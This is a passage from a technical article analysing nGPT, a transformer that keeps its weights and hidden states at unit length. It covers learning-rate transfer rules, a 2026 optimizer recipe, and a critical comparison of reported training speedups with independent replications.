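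Adam's steps are not exactly at right angles to the weights, partly because m still contains gradients from earlier steps. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, derive the angle for any step. For a vector of length one and no weight decay, their formula becomes

tan φ = η‖U‖ √(1 − c²) / (1 − ηc‖U‖)

where U is the update before multiplication by η, and c is the cosine similarity between U and w. A negative c means that the step points slightly outward. With a step of length 0.0073 and c = −0.1, the vector turns only 0.6% less than it would with c = 0. In their own experiments, on optimizers that fix the length of whole weight matrices and of their updates, c also had little direct effect on the angle.

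The same experiments show that controlling the angle does not remove the need to choose a learning-rate schedule. Decaying the learning rate faster sped up early training but could make later training worse.

### Normalizing the right copy of the weights

Large training runs often keep two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates its own copy, usually in higher numerical precision, and the training code then copies the result into the model. Loshchilov and colleagues warn of a common bug in which the code normalizes the model's copy but not the optimizer's.

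The bug is easy to miss because the forward pass can still receive unit vectors and the loss still falls. But the optimizer's vectors keep getting longer, with no weight decay to limit them. Under the random-gradient assumption of Kosson and colleagues, the squared length grows by about η²d per step, or 0.001 in the running example. After 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the vector would have a length of 3.4 and would turn less than a third as far per step as it should. The effective learning rate would therefore fall unintentionally during training.

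The fix is to normalize the optimizer's copy first and then write it into the model. When the code splits a vector across several processors, it must also add up the squared entries from all of them before dividing by the vector's length. Developers can check for the bug by measuring the lengths of the optimizer's vectors. NVIDIA's public version of nGPT keeps the normalization in the training script rather than the model definition. Loshchilov and colleagues offer that code as an illustration, not for production use.

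### Learning rates for the scaling factors

The learned factors, such as α and s_z, have no fixed length, so s_init and s_scale control how quickly they change. Setting s_scale to 1/√d, the usual choice, lets them change at about the same relative rate as the weights. A unit vector with 1,024 entries has a typical entry of 1/√1,024, or about 0.031, which can double in 31 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. A factor stored as 0.031 can double just as quickly, whereas one stored as 1 would need 1,000 steps.

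For example, suppose a step size α has s_init = 0.05 and s_scale = 0.031. The optimizer initially stores 0.031, and the forward pass multiplies it by 0.05/0.031 ≈ 1.6 to get 0.05. When Adam changes the stored number by 0.001, α changes by 0.0016, so it could rise from 0.05 to 0.25 in 125 steps. With s_scale = 1, each step would change α by 0.00005, and the same rise would take 4,000 steps.

When Loshchilov and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on sequences of 8,000 tokens, its loss became unusually sensitive to the learning rate. Making α learn about a third as fast restored a smooth relationship between the loss and the learning rate.

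### Why a small model's learning rate fails on a larger one

Trying many learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so engineers prefer to find a good one on a small model and reuse it. This works only if the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows, which is called learning-rate transfer. Shigida and colleagues found that the original nGPT recipe lacks this property, even though it keeps norms fixed and adjusts several settings to the width d. When they widened a 12-layer nGPT from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, training every model on about 21 billion tokens, the best learning rate shifted. It also shifted when they increased width, depth and training length together.

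The angle formula partly explains this. Adam moves every entry by about the learning rate η, so the step is longer for a vector with more entries. At the same η, quadrupling the width doubles the angle. To keep the angle constant, η must scale as d^(−1/2), which is the rule Shigida and colleagues use for the input embeddings.

For the other matrices, the important quantity is how much a step changes the matrix's output. Each output is the dot product of a weight vector and the state h, whose entries have a typical size of 1/√d. At the start of training, when the two are unrelated, the output also has a typical size of 1/√d. A step adds a vector with entries of about ±η to the weights. How much this changes the output depends on the signs:

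- If the signs of the step are unrelated to those of h, the contributions mostly cancel and the output changes by about η.
- If every sign matches, the contributions add up and the output changes by about η√d.

With d = 1,024 and η = 0.001, the output has a typical size of 0.031, and a step changes it by 0.001 without alignment and by 0.032 with full alignment. At four times the width, the typical output falls to 0.016, while the change stays at 0.001 without alignment and grows to 0.064 with full alignment. Relative to the output, the change has doubled in the first case and quadrupled in the second. To keep this relative change constant, the learning rate must be proportional to d^(−1/2) without alignment and to 1/d with full alignment.

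The maximal update parametrization (μP), a widely used set of rules for ordinary transformers, assumes full alignment. Shigida and colleagues measured the alignment in a 12-layer nGPT and found that it was partial. On a scale where 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment, the values were much higher during a short early period and then settled between 0.5 and 0.6. An average that gave more weight to the steps that reduced the loss most was close to 0.75, so their rules use d^(−3/4). They acknowledge that this weighting isn't obviously the right one. A single exponent also can't capture how alignment changes throughout training, so the main evidence for 3/4 is how well the resulting learning rates transfer.

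The rules for the new version, nuGPT (written νGPT), take each setting from a small base model and multiply it by a power of the ratio between the new model and the base. The last column of the table gives the result for a model with four times the width, twice the depth and eight times as many training steps.

| Setting | Original nGPT | nuGPT | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of all weights | Same as base | × (length ratio)^(−1/3) | × 0.5 |
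| Further factor for input embeddings | None | × (width ratio)^(−1/2) | × 0.5 |
| Further factor for other matrices and output embeddings | None | × (width ratio)^(−3/4) | × 0.35 |
| Starting value of α_A and α_M | 0.05 | 0.05 × (depth ratio)^(−1) | 0.025 |
| Starting value of s_z | 1 | (width ratio)^(1/2) | 2 |
| s_scale for α_A, α_M, s_qk and s_z | 1/√d | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The starting value of s_z rises with width because cosines between random vectors shrink as width grows, and a larger scale keeps the initial logits the same size. Fixing s_scale at 0.03, roughly its original value at d = 1,024, stops the factors from learning faster in wider models. Builders can also tune constant multipliers for the two embedding tables on the base model. Shigida and colleagues found that the output embeddings were learning too fast and halved their learning rate.

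The width rule has the strongest support. In the series of models where the original nGPT failed, the best learning rate for nuGPT stayed essentially constant. With μP's exponents, the best learning rate drifted slightly upward as the models got wider, though transfer was still decent.

The case for the depth rule is weaker. From 8 to 128 layers, the original nGPT already transferred fairly well, although the deepest models became somewhat unstable. The researchers suggest that it transferred because α starts small and can adjust during training, which reduces how much extra layers disturb the state. Dividing the starting α by the depth ratio made the deep models less sensitive to the learning rate. But in the original nGPT, the trained α fell only with about the square root of depth, so training does not seem to lead to the rule's proportions. Lowering the matrices' learning rate with depth,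 as an older method for ordinary transformers does, broke the transfer.

The rule for adjusting the learning rate to training length is empirical. Shigida and colleagues trained one model for different numbers of steps and found that the best learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps. Earlier measurements on ordinary transformers gave an exponent of 0.32, and *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) supports the same value in a different setting, where whole weight matrices are kept at a fixed norm. Two theoretical analyses predict a square root instead, and nobody has explained the difference.

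With all the rules in place, the best learning rate transferred across models as width, depth and training length increased together, at 20 training tokens per parameter. The final loss matched that of a well-tuned original nGPT or was slightly lower. nuGPT therefore mainly reduces the compute needed to find a good learning rate and does little to improve the final model.

These results apply to one family of dense transformers trained with Adam. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) describes them as limited to a narrow class of architectures. Another approach keeps the ordinary architecture and fixes the norm of each weight matrix and each update. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), this kept the best learning rate within a factor of about 1.4 across wide ranges of width and depth.

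### The 2026 recipe

Loshchilov and Ginsburg developed a more complex procedure for their hybrid models, which have up to 30 billion parameters and reached the baseline's loss with about half as many training tokens. Two of the procedure's main parts deal with the size of the gradients, and two with the size of the steps.

**Logit gradient preconditioning.** The first problem appeared in a dense nGPT with 8 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. After an initial period, the mean of the logit scale s_z grew logarithmically, which means that each tenfold increase in training steps added about the same amount. This growth affects more than the sharpness of the predictions. If u stands for the logits before scaling and z for the scaled ones, the gradient that flows back into the network is

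∂L/∂u = s_z ⊙ ∂L/∂z

A rising s_z therefore multiplies the gradients of all earlier layers by a rising number that is not part of the learning-rate schedule. Loshchilov and Ginsburg suggest that it may contribute to the growth of gradients often seen in long training runs. They leave the forward pass alone and replace the backward multiplier:

∂L/∂u ← (s_z / mean(s_z))^q ⊙ ∂L/∂z

Loshchilov and Ginsburg use q = 1. In a vocabulary with a mean scale of 60, tokens with scales of 90 and 30 then get multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5. This keeps the relative differences between tokens and removes the common factor. Training still updates the factors in s_z with their ordinary gradient. The result is no longer the exact gradient of the loss, but the change did no visible harm in preliminary experiments. It is meant to make training easier to control, and they do not claim that it lowers the loss.

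**GatedAdamW.** Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, √v, which cancels a slowly changing common factor only while √v is much larger than ε. In these models it usually isn't, so the correction is still needed. At the end of training, the median √v was 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ in the 30-billion-parameter model, while ε is normally 10⁻⁸. Removing the common factor from the gradients makes √v even smaller.

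When √v is well below ε, Adam takes much smaller steps than the learning rate implies. GatedAdamW turns this side effect into an adjustable gate. It replaces ε with a much smaller constant, ε_num = 10⁻¹⁴, for numerical safety and a separate threshold, ε_gate = 10⁻⁸:

D = √v + ε_num

γ = D^a / (D^a + ε_gate^a)

w ← w − η γ ⊙ m/D

The full method corrects m and v for their starting values of zero, as Adam normally does, and allows weight decay, which nGPT sets to zero. The exponent a controls how sharply the gate closes. With a = 1 and ε_num = 0, the formula is exactly Adam. At the median of the largest model, Adam's gate lets through 9% of the full step. Loshchilov and Ginsburg use a = 0.5, which lets through 24%. Above the threshold, the softer gate lets through less of the step than Adam's does, 76% compared with 91% at √v = 10⁻⁷.

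Models with 1 to 7 billion parameters reached the same loss with 15–20% fewer training tokens at a = 0.5 than at a = 1, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate for a = 1 separately at each size.

**Logarithmic decay.** After any warmup, let r be the fraction of the remaining training that is complete. The learning rate follows

η(r) = η_min + (η_max − η_min) [1 − log(1 + r/ρ) / log(1 + 1/ρ)]

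A small ρ makes the learning rate fall quickly and then level off. With ρ = 0.05, as in the experiments, and a final rate of zero, the learning rate is at 64% of its peak after a tenth of the decay and at 21% halfway through. A cosine schedule would be at 98% and 50%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg argue that nGPT suits such a schedule because it has no weight decay to interact with the learning rate. The lack of weight decay makes the schedule easier to reason about, but it doesn't show that an early drop is best. Xiao and colleagues found that a faster decay did harm later in training, and the ablations in *Training nGPT* do not compare the two schedules' losses.

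**The angular step cap.** The last main part limits the angle directly. Let w be a unit vector before the step and w′ the result of the step before normalization. The code removes the part of w′ that lies along w and computes the angle of the turn:

t = w′ − (w · w′) w

φ = atan2(‖t‖, w · w′)

The function atan2 returns the angle whose tangent is the ratio of its two arguments. If φ exceeds the limit θ_max, the code replaces w′ with a point in the same direction at exactly the limit:

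w′ ← cos(θ_max) w + sin(θ_max) t/‖t‖

The cap covers all normalized vectors except the embeddings. It rises from 0 to 1 degree over the first tenth of training, so it acts as a warmup for those vectors even if the learning rate starts at its peak.

Judging from the other settings, the cap is likely to matter early in training, while the cap is still rising, and much less once the learning rate has fallen. The peak learning rate is C/√d, with C = 0.24 for the three smallest models and 0.12 for the largest, and β₁ is 0.975. With these values, the width cancels out of Kosson and colleagues' formula. For random gradients, the formula gives a turn per step of 1.5 degrees in the three smallest models and 0.8 degrees in the largest, before the gate shrinks it.

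The recipe also includes three smaller additions. Before Adam averages the gradients, tangent projection removes the part of each one that points along its weight vector, since normalization would discard that part anyway. This lowered the loss slightly at 1 billion parameters and by even less at 7 billion. Exploration noise, which randomly nudges weights that receive almost no gradient, lowered the loss by at most 0.1%. A limit on how much v can grow in one step guards against gradient spikes, but switching it off gave comparable results.

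The learning rates of s_z and most Mamba-2 parameters also warm up over the first tenth of training. Loshchilov and Ginsburg chose the length of these warmups in smaller experiments and used them in every nGPT run they report, so it is unclear whether the large models need them. Shigida and colleagues trained dense models of up to 3.22 billion parameters without any warmup, which suggests that any need for it may come from the hybrid architecture or the higher learning rates rather than from normalization.

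Several other settings also come from limited tuning. The scaling factors no longer use s_scale = 1/√d and instead have their own peak learning rates, 0.5 for s_z and 0.2 for α and s_qk. The learning rate is 1.5 times as high for the expert matrices as for the other weights, and twice as high for the routers. Loshchilov and Ginsburg say that these two multipliers may be unnecessary and that they lacked the computing power to test this at scale.

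They also lowered C by hand as the models grew, from 0.24 to 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12. The 30-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate was 43% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Under the nuGPT rules for width and training length, it would have been 48% for the attention and MLP matrices. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different architectures and schedules. But it is a single comparison, and nobody has yet tested the nuGPT rules on the hybrid models.

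## Judging the reported training speedups

Loshchilov and colleagues based their claim of a 4- to 20-fold speedup on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. At each size, they trained nGPT and an ordinary transformer on OpenWebText, an open approximation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The ordinary transformer had RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU but no QK normalization. Both models used the same 32,000-token vocabulary and a batch size of 512 sequences.

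The claim concerns the token speedup, the number of training tokens the ordinary model needs to reach a given loss divided by the number nGPT needs. With 1 billion parameters and training sequences of 4,000 tokens (a context length of 4k), the ordinary model took 200,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens, to reach a validation loss that nGPT reached after 20,000 steps, a speedup of 10. For both model sizes, the speedup was about 4 at a context length of 1k, 10 at 4k and 20 at 8k. Accuracy on standard language tasks followed a similar pattern.

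### Why the speedup depends on where one measures it

Late in training the loss falls slowly, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens. Suppose that an ordinary model's loss after D billion tokens is

L(D) = 2 + D^(−0.3)

and that a new design's loss is always 0.05 lower. The new design needs only 13.6 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's loss at 20 billion, a speedup of 1.5. To match its loss at 400 billion tokens, the new design needs 166 billion, a speedup of 2.4. The speedup has grown although the gap in loss has not.

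The nGPT speedup grows with the length of training. In the notes to their public code, Loshchilov and colleagues write that the fourfold speedup at a context length of 1k appears after about 200,000 steps, when nGPT reaches the loss that the ordinary model reaches after 800,000. They expect a smaller speedup from shorter runs. The speedups of 4 and 10 therefore apply to very long runs of small models, with 400 or more training tokens per parameter.

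The speedup may increase with context length for more than one reason. Every batch held 512 sequences, so a training step covered about 0.5 million tokens at 1k, 2.1 million at 4k and 4.2 million at 8k. For the same number of tokens, models with longer contexts took fewer and larger steps. If large batches suit nGPT better than the ordinary transformer, they would raise the speedup even if context length had no effect. Franke and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer did best with slightly smaller batches than anGPT, their approximately normalized design. The 2024 experiments can't separate the two effects for nGPT, because the number of tokens per batch always rose with context length.

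### From tokens to hours

Each nGPT step also took longer, by 80% at 4k and 60% at 8k. The speedup in training time is

time speedup = token speedup / (1 + extra time per step)

At 4k this gives 10/1.8, or about 5.6, and at 8k, 20/1.6, or 12.5. Loshchilov and colleagues gave no overhead for 1k. They attributed the extra time partly to unoptimized code and partly to nGPT's six normalizations per layer, compared with two in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's normalizations were fused, meaning the GPU computed them together with neighboring operations instead of in separate passes over memory.

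Later measurements suggest that unoptimized code was the main reason for the extra time per step. Franke and colleagues timed 0.5-billion-parameter models at a context length of 2k and found that nGPT took 0.155 seconds per step, 9.6% more than the 0.142 seconds for an ordinary transformer with QK normalization. After training, nGPT ran about 3% slower. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026), a study by a team that includes Technion researchers, timed single layers on a recent NVIDIA chip and found almost no extra time once the operations were fused. With an overhead of 9.6%, a tenfold token speedup would still be a ninefold speedup in time, so the main question is whether the token speedup is real.

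### The precision of the stored weights

In the 2024 experiments, the weight matrices of both models were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the 32-bit format float32. Many training programs do their arithmetic in bfloat16 for speed but keep a float32 copy of the weights, because rounding to bfloat16 can erase small updates.

For a weight near 0.05, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.00024 apart, so an update smaller than half that, 0.00012, rounds back to the old value. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve from 0.001 to zero, it is below 0.00012 for the last 23% of training. Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, nearly every update to this weight would be lost during that period. The gaps are wider for larger weights, which could hurt an ordinary transformer more because its weight vectors have no fixed length.

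Loshchilov and colleagues found the problem when they rebuilt their experiments in nanoGPT, a small public training library. Switching the stored weights from float32 to bfloat16 affected nGPT only moderately but greatly degraded the ordinary transformer. They warn that the public code shows a larger speedup than it should, and a larger one than their internal experiments did. They suggest that nGPT may be less sensitive to low precision, in which case float32 would give a smaller speedup, but they also say that something may be wrong with the code. Since the internal library apparently handled precision better, we can't tell from this warning how much rounding contributed to the published figures.

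Joe Li's reproduction, sponsored by the AI company Nous Research, gives a better indication. In the GitHub repository JoeLi12345/nGPT (2025), Li reports training 0.5-billion-parameter models on OpenWebText with float32 weights, otherwise following NVIDIA's specifications as closely as possible. At about 200 billion tokens, the speedup was roughly 1.5 to 2 times at a context length of 1k and 4 times at 4k, less than half of NVIDIA's figures. Li's nGPT closely matched NVIDIA's results, but the ordinary transformer did better than NVIDIA's, as one would expect if bfloat16 had worsened NVIDIA's baseline.

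The reproduction does not measure the effect of precision exactly. Li estimated the speedups by eye from graphs, and NVIDIA's figures come from runs of about 400 billion tokens, twice as long as Li's. Li also saw larger speedups in longer runs, so part of the difference between the two sets of results may come from Li's shorter training. Li lists one initial learning rate for each context length, 0.0015 at 1k and 0.003 at 4k, although the best value usually falls as runs get longer.

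However, Franke and colleagues trained in mixed precision, which normally keeps the weights in float32, and their ordinary transformer only matched the loss NVIDIA had reported instead of beating it. They trained for only 10,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, and rounding may do most of its damage in longer runs. Testing this directly would require training the same ordinary model for hundreds of billions of tokens with each kind of weight storage.

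There is good evidence that nGPT tolerates rounding better than an ordinary transformer. In *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit*, researchers rounded the weights and activations of two 3.6-billion-parameter models, one of each type, to a 4-bit format. The relative error in individual weights, activations and their products was the same for both, but it differed once the products were added up to form a dot product.

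Rounding errors in different products are nearly independent, so they partly cancel in the sum. The products themselves cancel less if they have a slight positive correlation ρ, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. For a sum of D products, such a correlation multiplies the ratio of signal power to noise power by about

1 + Dρ

The researchers measured an average ρ of 0.0013 in nGPT and 0.00009 in the ordinary model. With D = 4,096, the multipliers are 6.4 and 1.4, so nGPT should have a 4.6-fold advantage, and the measured advantage was about fivefold. When the researchers added random noise to all the weights, the ordinary model's loss also rose 3.5 times as fast as nGPT's. Researchers do not yet know why training produces the correlation.

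Tolerating rounding error helps anyone who trains at low precision, but it is a different advantage from learning more from each token. A comparison that stores both models' weights in bfloat16 measures both advantages together.

### Giving the baseline QK normalization

QK normalization also works in an ordinary transformer, but the 2024 baseline did not use it. Franke and colleagues tested how much this omission mattered. To check their code, they first trained 0.5-billion-parameter models with a context length of 1k on about 5 billion tokens of OpenWebText, and their final losses for both nGPT and the ordinary transformer matched NVIDIA's. When they added QK normalization to the ordinary transformer, its loss fell by 2.6%.

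In another of their experiments, on 10 billion tokens, QK normalization improved the ordinary transformer's loss by 2.1%, while full nGPT improved it by 3.0%. So in short runs, an ordinary transformer can get about two thirds of nGPT's advantage by adding QK normalization alone.

This result and NVIDIA's ablation can both be true, even though removing QK normalization from nGPT barely raised the loss in the ablation. Loshchilov and colleagues concluded that QK normalization does not explain nGPT's better performance. But nGPT's unit-length states and weights already keep queries and keys within a narrow range, whereas an ordinary transformer has no such limit and so has more to gain from QK normalization. Adding it to the baseline is the more relevant test of a speedup, because the speedup is measured against that model.

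The benefit of QK normalization also depends on the learning rate. *SimpleGPT* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary transformers with and without it. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on about 50 billion tokens, the normalization made almost no difference. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it helped only slightly at a learning rate of 0.0002 and clearly more at 0.002, where the model without it was already having trouble converging. The 2.6% figure is therefore specific to one setting. A baseline without QK normalization may still do well at a low learning rate but cannot benefit from a high one.

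Franke and colleagues also measured speedups on the SlimPajama dataset, using 0.5-billion-parameter models, a context length of 2k and budgets from 5 to 70 billion tokens. On average, nGPT was 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary transformer without QK normalization, but only 1.29 times as fast as one with it. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that QK normalization alone made training about 1.4 times as fast. After accounting for the 9.6% overhead, nGPT was about 1.18 times as fast in training time as the transformer with QK normalization.

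These runs used one random seed per setting, and the longest used 140 tokens per parameter, far fewer than NVIDIA's. Since the speedup tends to grow with training length, 1.29 may underestimate what nGPT would gain in a longer run. Franke and colleagues were proposing a rival design, but they ran an extra search over nGPT's settings to make the comparison fair.

### Repeated data and the choice of learning rate

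Even without QK normalization, the speedup on SlimPajama fell well short of the 4 to 20 times that NVIDIA reported. Franke and colleagues suggest that differences in data, training length, settings or code could explain the gap. NVIDIA trained on OpenWebText, which contains only about 9 billion tokens, so its longest runs passed over the data up to 50 times, while the SlimPajama runs never completed one pass.

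Repeating data can inflate a speedup even when both models train on the same dataset. In the tenfold result at 4k, nGPT reached the target loss after about 40 billion tokens, or between four and five passes over OpenWebText. The ordinary model needed about 400 billion tokens, or 44 passes. A model learns less from a text with each repeat, so most of the ordinary model's extra tokens helped it much less than fresh ones would have. A larger dataset would probably have let it reach the target sooner, and would have helped nGPT less because nGPT repeated the data far fewer times.

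Performance leveled off in nGPT's longest runs, and Loshchilov and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were nearly at capacity. Repeated data could also make performance level off, and a run on fresh text would help distinguish the two explanations.

Learning rates are another source of error. NVIDIA tuned the initial learning rate for both models, starting with a detailed search on the smaller one at a context length of 1k. For the other settings, the researchers ran fewer trials to save compute and followed the trends they had seen. Shigida and colleagues found that nGPT's best learning rate shifts with width and training length, so someone who reuses a small nGPT's rate on a large one may underestimate the design.

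An untuned comparison can also favor nGPT. In *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit*, nGPT reached nearly the same loss over a hundredfold range of learning rates, while the ordinary transformer got worse quickly on either side of its best value. If a tester gives both models an arbitrary learning rate, the ordinary model will probably end up further from its best loss. nGPT's flat loss curve suggests that the shifts Shigida and colleagues found may often raise its loss only slightly, although NVIDIA's 1-billion-parameter nGPT was unusually sensitive at 8k. A fair test therefore needs a separate learning-rate search for each model, size and token budget.

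### Results at larger scale

*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* also includes a much longer comparison at ordinary bfloat16 precision. The researchers trained dense 1.2-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's Nemotron data, using the original nGPT recipe and a context length of 8k. The final loss was 1.46 for nGPT and 1.47 for the ordinary transformer. nGPT also scored slightly higher on all six benchmarks, including 36.2% against 33.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

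This result is hard to reconcile with a twentyfold speedup at 8k. If nGPT had matched the ordinary model's final loss after 50 billion tokens, the remaining 950 billion tokens would have lowered its loss by only about 0.01. A modest speedup is much more plausible. The researchers gave nGPT half the ordinary model's learning rate and the same type of schedule, and a separate search for the best settings at this size might have widened the gap somewhat.

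Loshchilov and Ginsburg got a larger gain with their 2026 recipe. They compared normalized and ordinary versions of hybrid Mamba-transformer models with mixture-of-experts layers, again at 8k. The table lists total parameters, but only some are active for any one token, about 3.2 billion in the largest model.

| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary model's validation loss | nGPT's validation loss | Reduction |
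|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 88 billion | 1.6435 | 1.5881 | 3.4% |
| 2B | 140 billion | 1.5230 | 1.4829 | 2.6% |
| 4B | 215 billion | 1.4330 | 1.3928 | 2.8% |
| 7B | 310 billion | 1.3680 | 1.3310 | 2.7% |
| 14B | 560 billion | 1.2827 | 1.2489 | 2.6% |
| 30B | 1,000 billion | 1.2113 | 1.1754 | 3.0% |

The 30-billion-parameter nGPT needed about half as many tokens as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. Allowing for an overhead of about 6%, it reached that loss about 1.9 times as fast. The advantage did not shrink as the models grew, which matters because many changes that help small models stop helping large ones.

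The speedup is consistent with the gap in loss. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that the loss of their normalized models falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.054), where C is the amount of training compute. By this rule, a 3.0% lower validation loss corresponds to about 1.75 times the compute, and the 3.8% reduction in training loss at the same model size corresponds to about twice the compute. The rule describes models that grow along with their training data, so it is only a rough check on a comparison at fixed model size.

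Repeated data was also much less of a problem than in 2024. The dataset had about 500 billion unique tokens. Only the two largest models trained on more tokens than that, and the largest saw most of the dataset at least twice. Loshchilov and Ginsburg noticed that repetition worsened validation loss in these two models, and they too concluded that a repeated token helps training less than a new one.

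The comparison does not isolate normalization, however, because the two models also differed in how they were trained:

- **Schedule.** The ordinary model's learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then fell to 1% of its peak. nGPT's followed a logarithmic decay to zero.
- **Optimizer.** The ordinary model used AdamW with weight decay. nGPT used GatedAdamW without weight decay and with longer running averages of the gradients.
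- **Tuning.** NVIDIA colleagues supplied the ordinary model's results and recommended settings. Loshchilov and Ginsburg chose nGPT's settings themselves, and at 30 billion parameters its peak learning rate was 0.0027, more than twice the ordinary model's 0.0012.

The instructions for converting the ordinary model to nGPT include adding QK normalization, which suggests that this baseline lacked it too. The omission probably matters less here because hybrid models of this kind have few attention layers.

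In one ablation on nGPT models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, GatedAdamW's softer gate alone saved 15–20% of the training tokens. If the saving is similar at 30 billion parameters, nGPT with Adam's usual gate would need about 60% of the ordinary model's tokens instead of 50%, a speedup of 1.6 to 1.7 times.

The remaining speedup still comes from a combination of normalization, the schedule, the other optimizer changes and the tuning. Loshchilov and Ginsburg attribute the gain mainly to the normalized design together with the complete recipe. Separating their effects would require training the ordinary hybrid with the same gate and schedule, and tuning it equally well. The softer gate might help the ordinary hybrid too, since it also used Adam's usual setting for small gradients.

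Some evidence suggests that the recipe matters a great deal. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* trained a hybrid of the same size and a similar architecture with the original nGPT approach, and its training loss was similar to the ordinary model's. But the comparison covered about 500 billion of a planned trillion tokens. In Loshchilov and Ginsburg's runs, nGPT's loss fell more slowly at first and faster later, so a comparison halfway through could miss part of its advantage. A smaller hybrid in the 4-bit study, trained on 36 billion tokens, did reach a lower loss with nGPT.

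### Comparing the claims

The table lists the comparisons. Both papers by Loshchilov and his coauthors come from NVIDIA, and Li and Franke and colleagues worked independently of the company. Shigida and colleagues, at Meta and Princeton, also trained nGPT independently, but they studied how its learning rate transfers between model sizes, so their work is not a replication of the speedup.

| Source | Model and context | Data | Baseline | Precision | Token speedup | Extra time per step |
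|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 0.5B and 1B dense; 1k, 4k, 8k | OpenWebText, up to about 50 passes | No QK normalization | bfloat16 weights | About 4, 10 and 20 | 80% at 4k, 60% at 8k |
| Li | 0.5B dense; 1k, 4k | OpenWebText, about 22 passes | Modeled on NVIDIA's | float32 weights | About 1.5–2 and 4 | — |
| Franke and colleagues | 0.5B dense; 2k | SlimPajama, less than one pass | With QK normalization | Mixed | 1.29 | 9.6% |
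| Franke and colleagues | 0.5B dense; 2k | SlimPajama, less than one pass | No QK normalization | Mixed | 1.8 | — |
| *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* | 1.2B dense; 8k | Nemotron, 1 trillion tokens | AdamW, similar schedule | bfloat16 training | No figure; loss 1.46 against 1.47 | Almost none in single-layer tests |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30B hybrid; 8k | Nemotron, about two passes | AdamW, different schedule | — | About 2 | About 6% |

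The last row gives the strongest evidence of a practical gain, because the model is large and the data resembles what companies use. The third row has the fairest baseline, but the models are small and the runs fairly short. No published comparison combines a large model with a baseline that has QK normalization, float32 weights and an equally well-tuned optimizer. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to expect a speedup between 1.3 and 2 times, and the higher end probably depends on the 2026 recipe.

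The same checks apply to any claim that a new architecture trains faster:

- **Target loss.** Find the loss at which the comparison was made, and the gap in loss at equal tokens. A large speedup late in training can correspond to a small gap.
- **End of schedule.** Compare runs that have each finished lowering their learning rate. A run stopped halfway usually has a higher loss than one planned to end there.
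- **Baseline features.** Give the ordinary model any inexpensive component that the new design includes, such as QK normalization.
- **Stored precision.** Check the format of the optimizer's copy of the weights. If float32 improves only the baseline, part of the speedup came from rounding.
- **Passes over the data.** Divide each model's tokens at the target loss by the number of unique tokens. The comparison is suspect if the slower model has repeated the data many more times.
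- **Tuning.** Look for separate searches over learning rate and batch size at each scale, with the best value inside the tested range and a similar number of trials for both models.
- **Optimizer and schedule.** Look for a run that trains the ordinary architecture with the new recipe. Without one, the speedup belongs to the whole package.
- **Training time.** Measure the time per step with equally optimized code on the same hardware, then divide the token speedup by the ratio of step times.
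- **Replication.** Give more weight to results that a separate group has reproduced, preferably with several random seeds.

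## Which part of the constraint produces the gain

nGPT changes several things at once. It fixes the length of the hidden state and of every weight vector, normalizes the output of each block, adds learned scaling factors and drops weight decay. Any of these changes, or a combination, could explain the faster training. If the fixed-length state is responsible, it is worth adopting for training speed alone. If the other changes are responsible, a builder could get the same speedup with an ordinary residual stream, and the case for a fixed length would have to rest on something else, such as interpretability.

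### The conditioning argument

One explanation is that normalization makes the optimization problem better conditioned. Franke and colleagues illustrate the idea with a quadratic function. With two variables, it is

f(x₁, x₂) = ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂²)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures in the two directions. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x₁ by 1 − ηλ₁ and x₂ by 1 − ηλ₂. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 1. The learning rate must stay below 2/100, or x₁ will grow instead of shrinking. At such a low rate, however, x₂ shrinks by less than 2% per step. The best compromise is η = 2/(λ₁ + λ₂), which shrinks both variables by the factor

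(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with κ = λ₁/λ₂

The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. At κ = 100, getting 100 times closer to the minimum takes about 230 steps. At κ = 10 it takes 23, and at κ = 1 a single step reaches the minimum.

The curvatures form a matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and dividing each column by its length makes both curvatures 1. Normalization can speed up learning this way, but this example favors it because the steep and shallow directions line up with the variables. A two-by-two curvature matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere already has columns of equal length, so normalizing them leaves its condition number at 19. Adam already does some of this rescaling because it adjusts the step for each weight separately.

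Franke and colleagues suggest that normalization helps Adam by steadying its gradient statistics. In their ordinary transformer, the variance of Adam's running average of the gradients spiked at the start of training, even with warmup. In their normalized design, the variance started near zero and changed gradually.

Loshchilov and colleagues measured a different condition number, that of the weight matrices. It is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, divided by the smallest. A matrix with a very high condition number nearly erases some directions of its input. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary transformer's attention matrices had much higher condition numbers than nGPT's at both model sizes.

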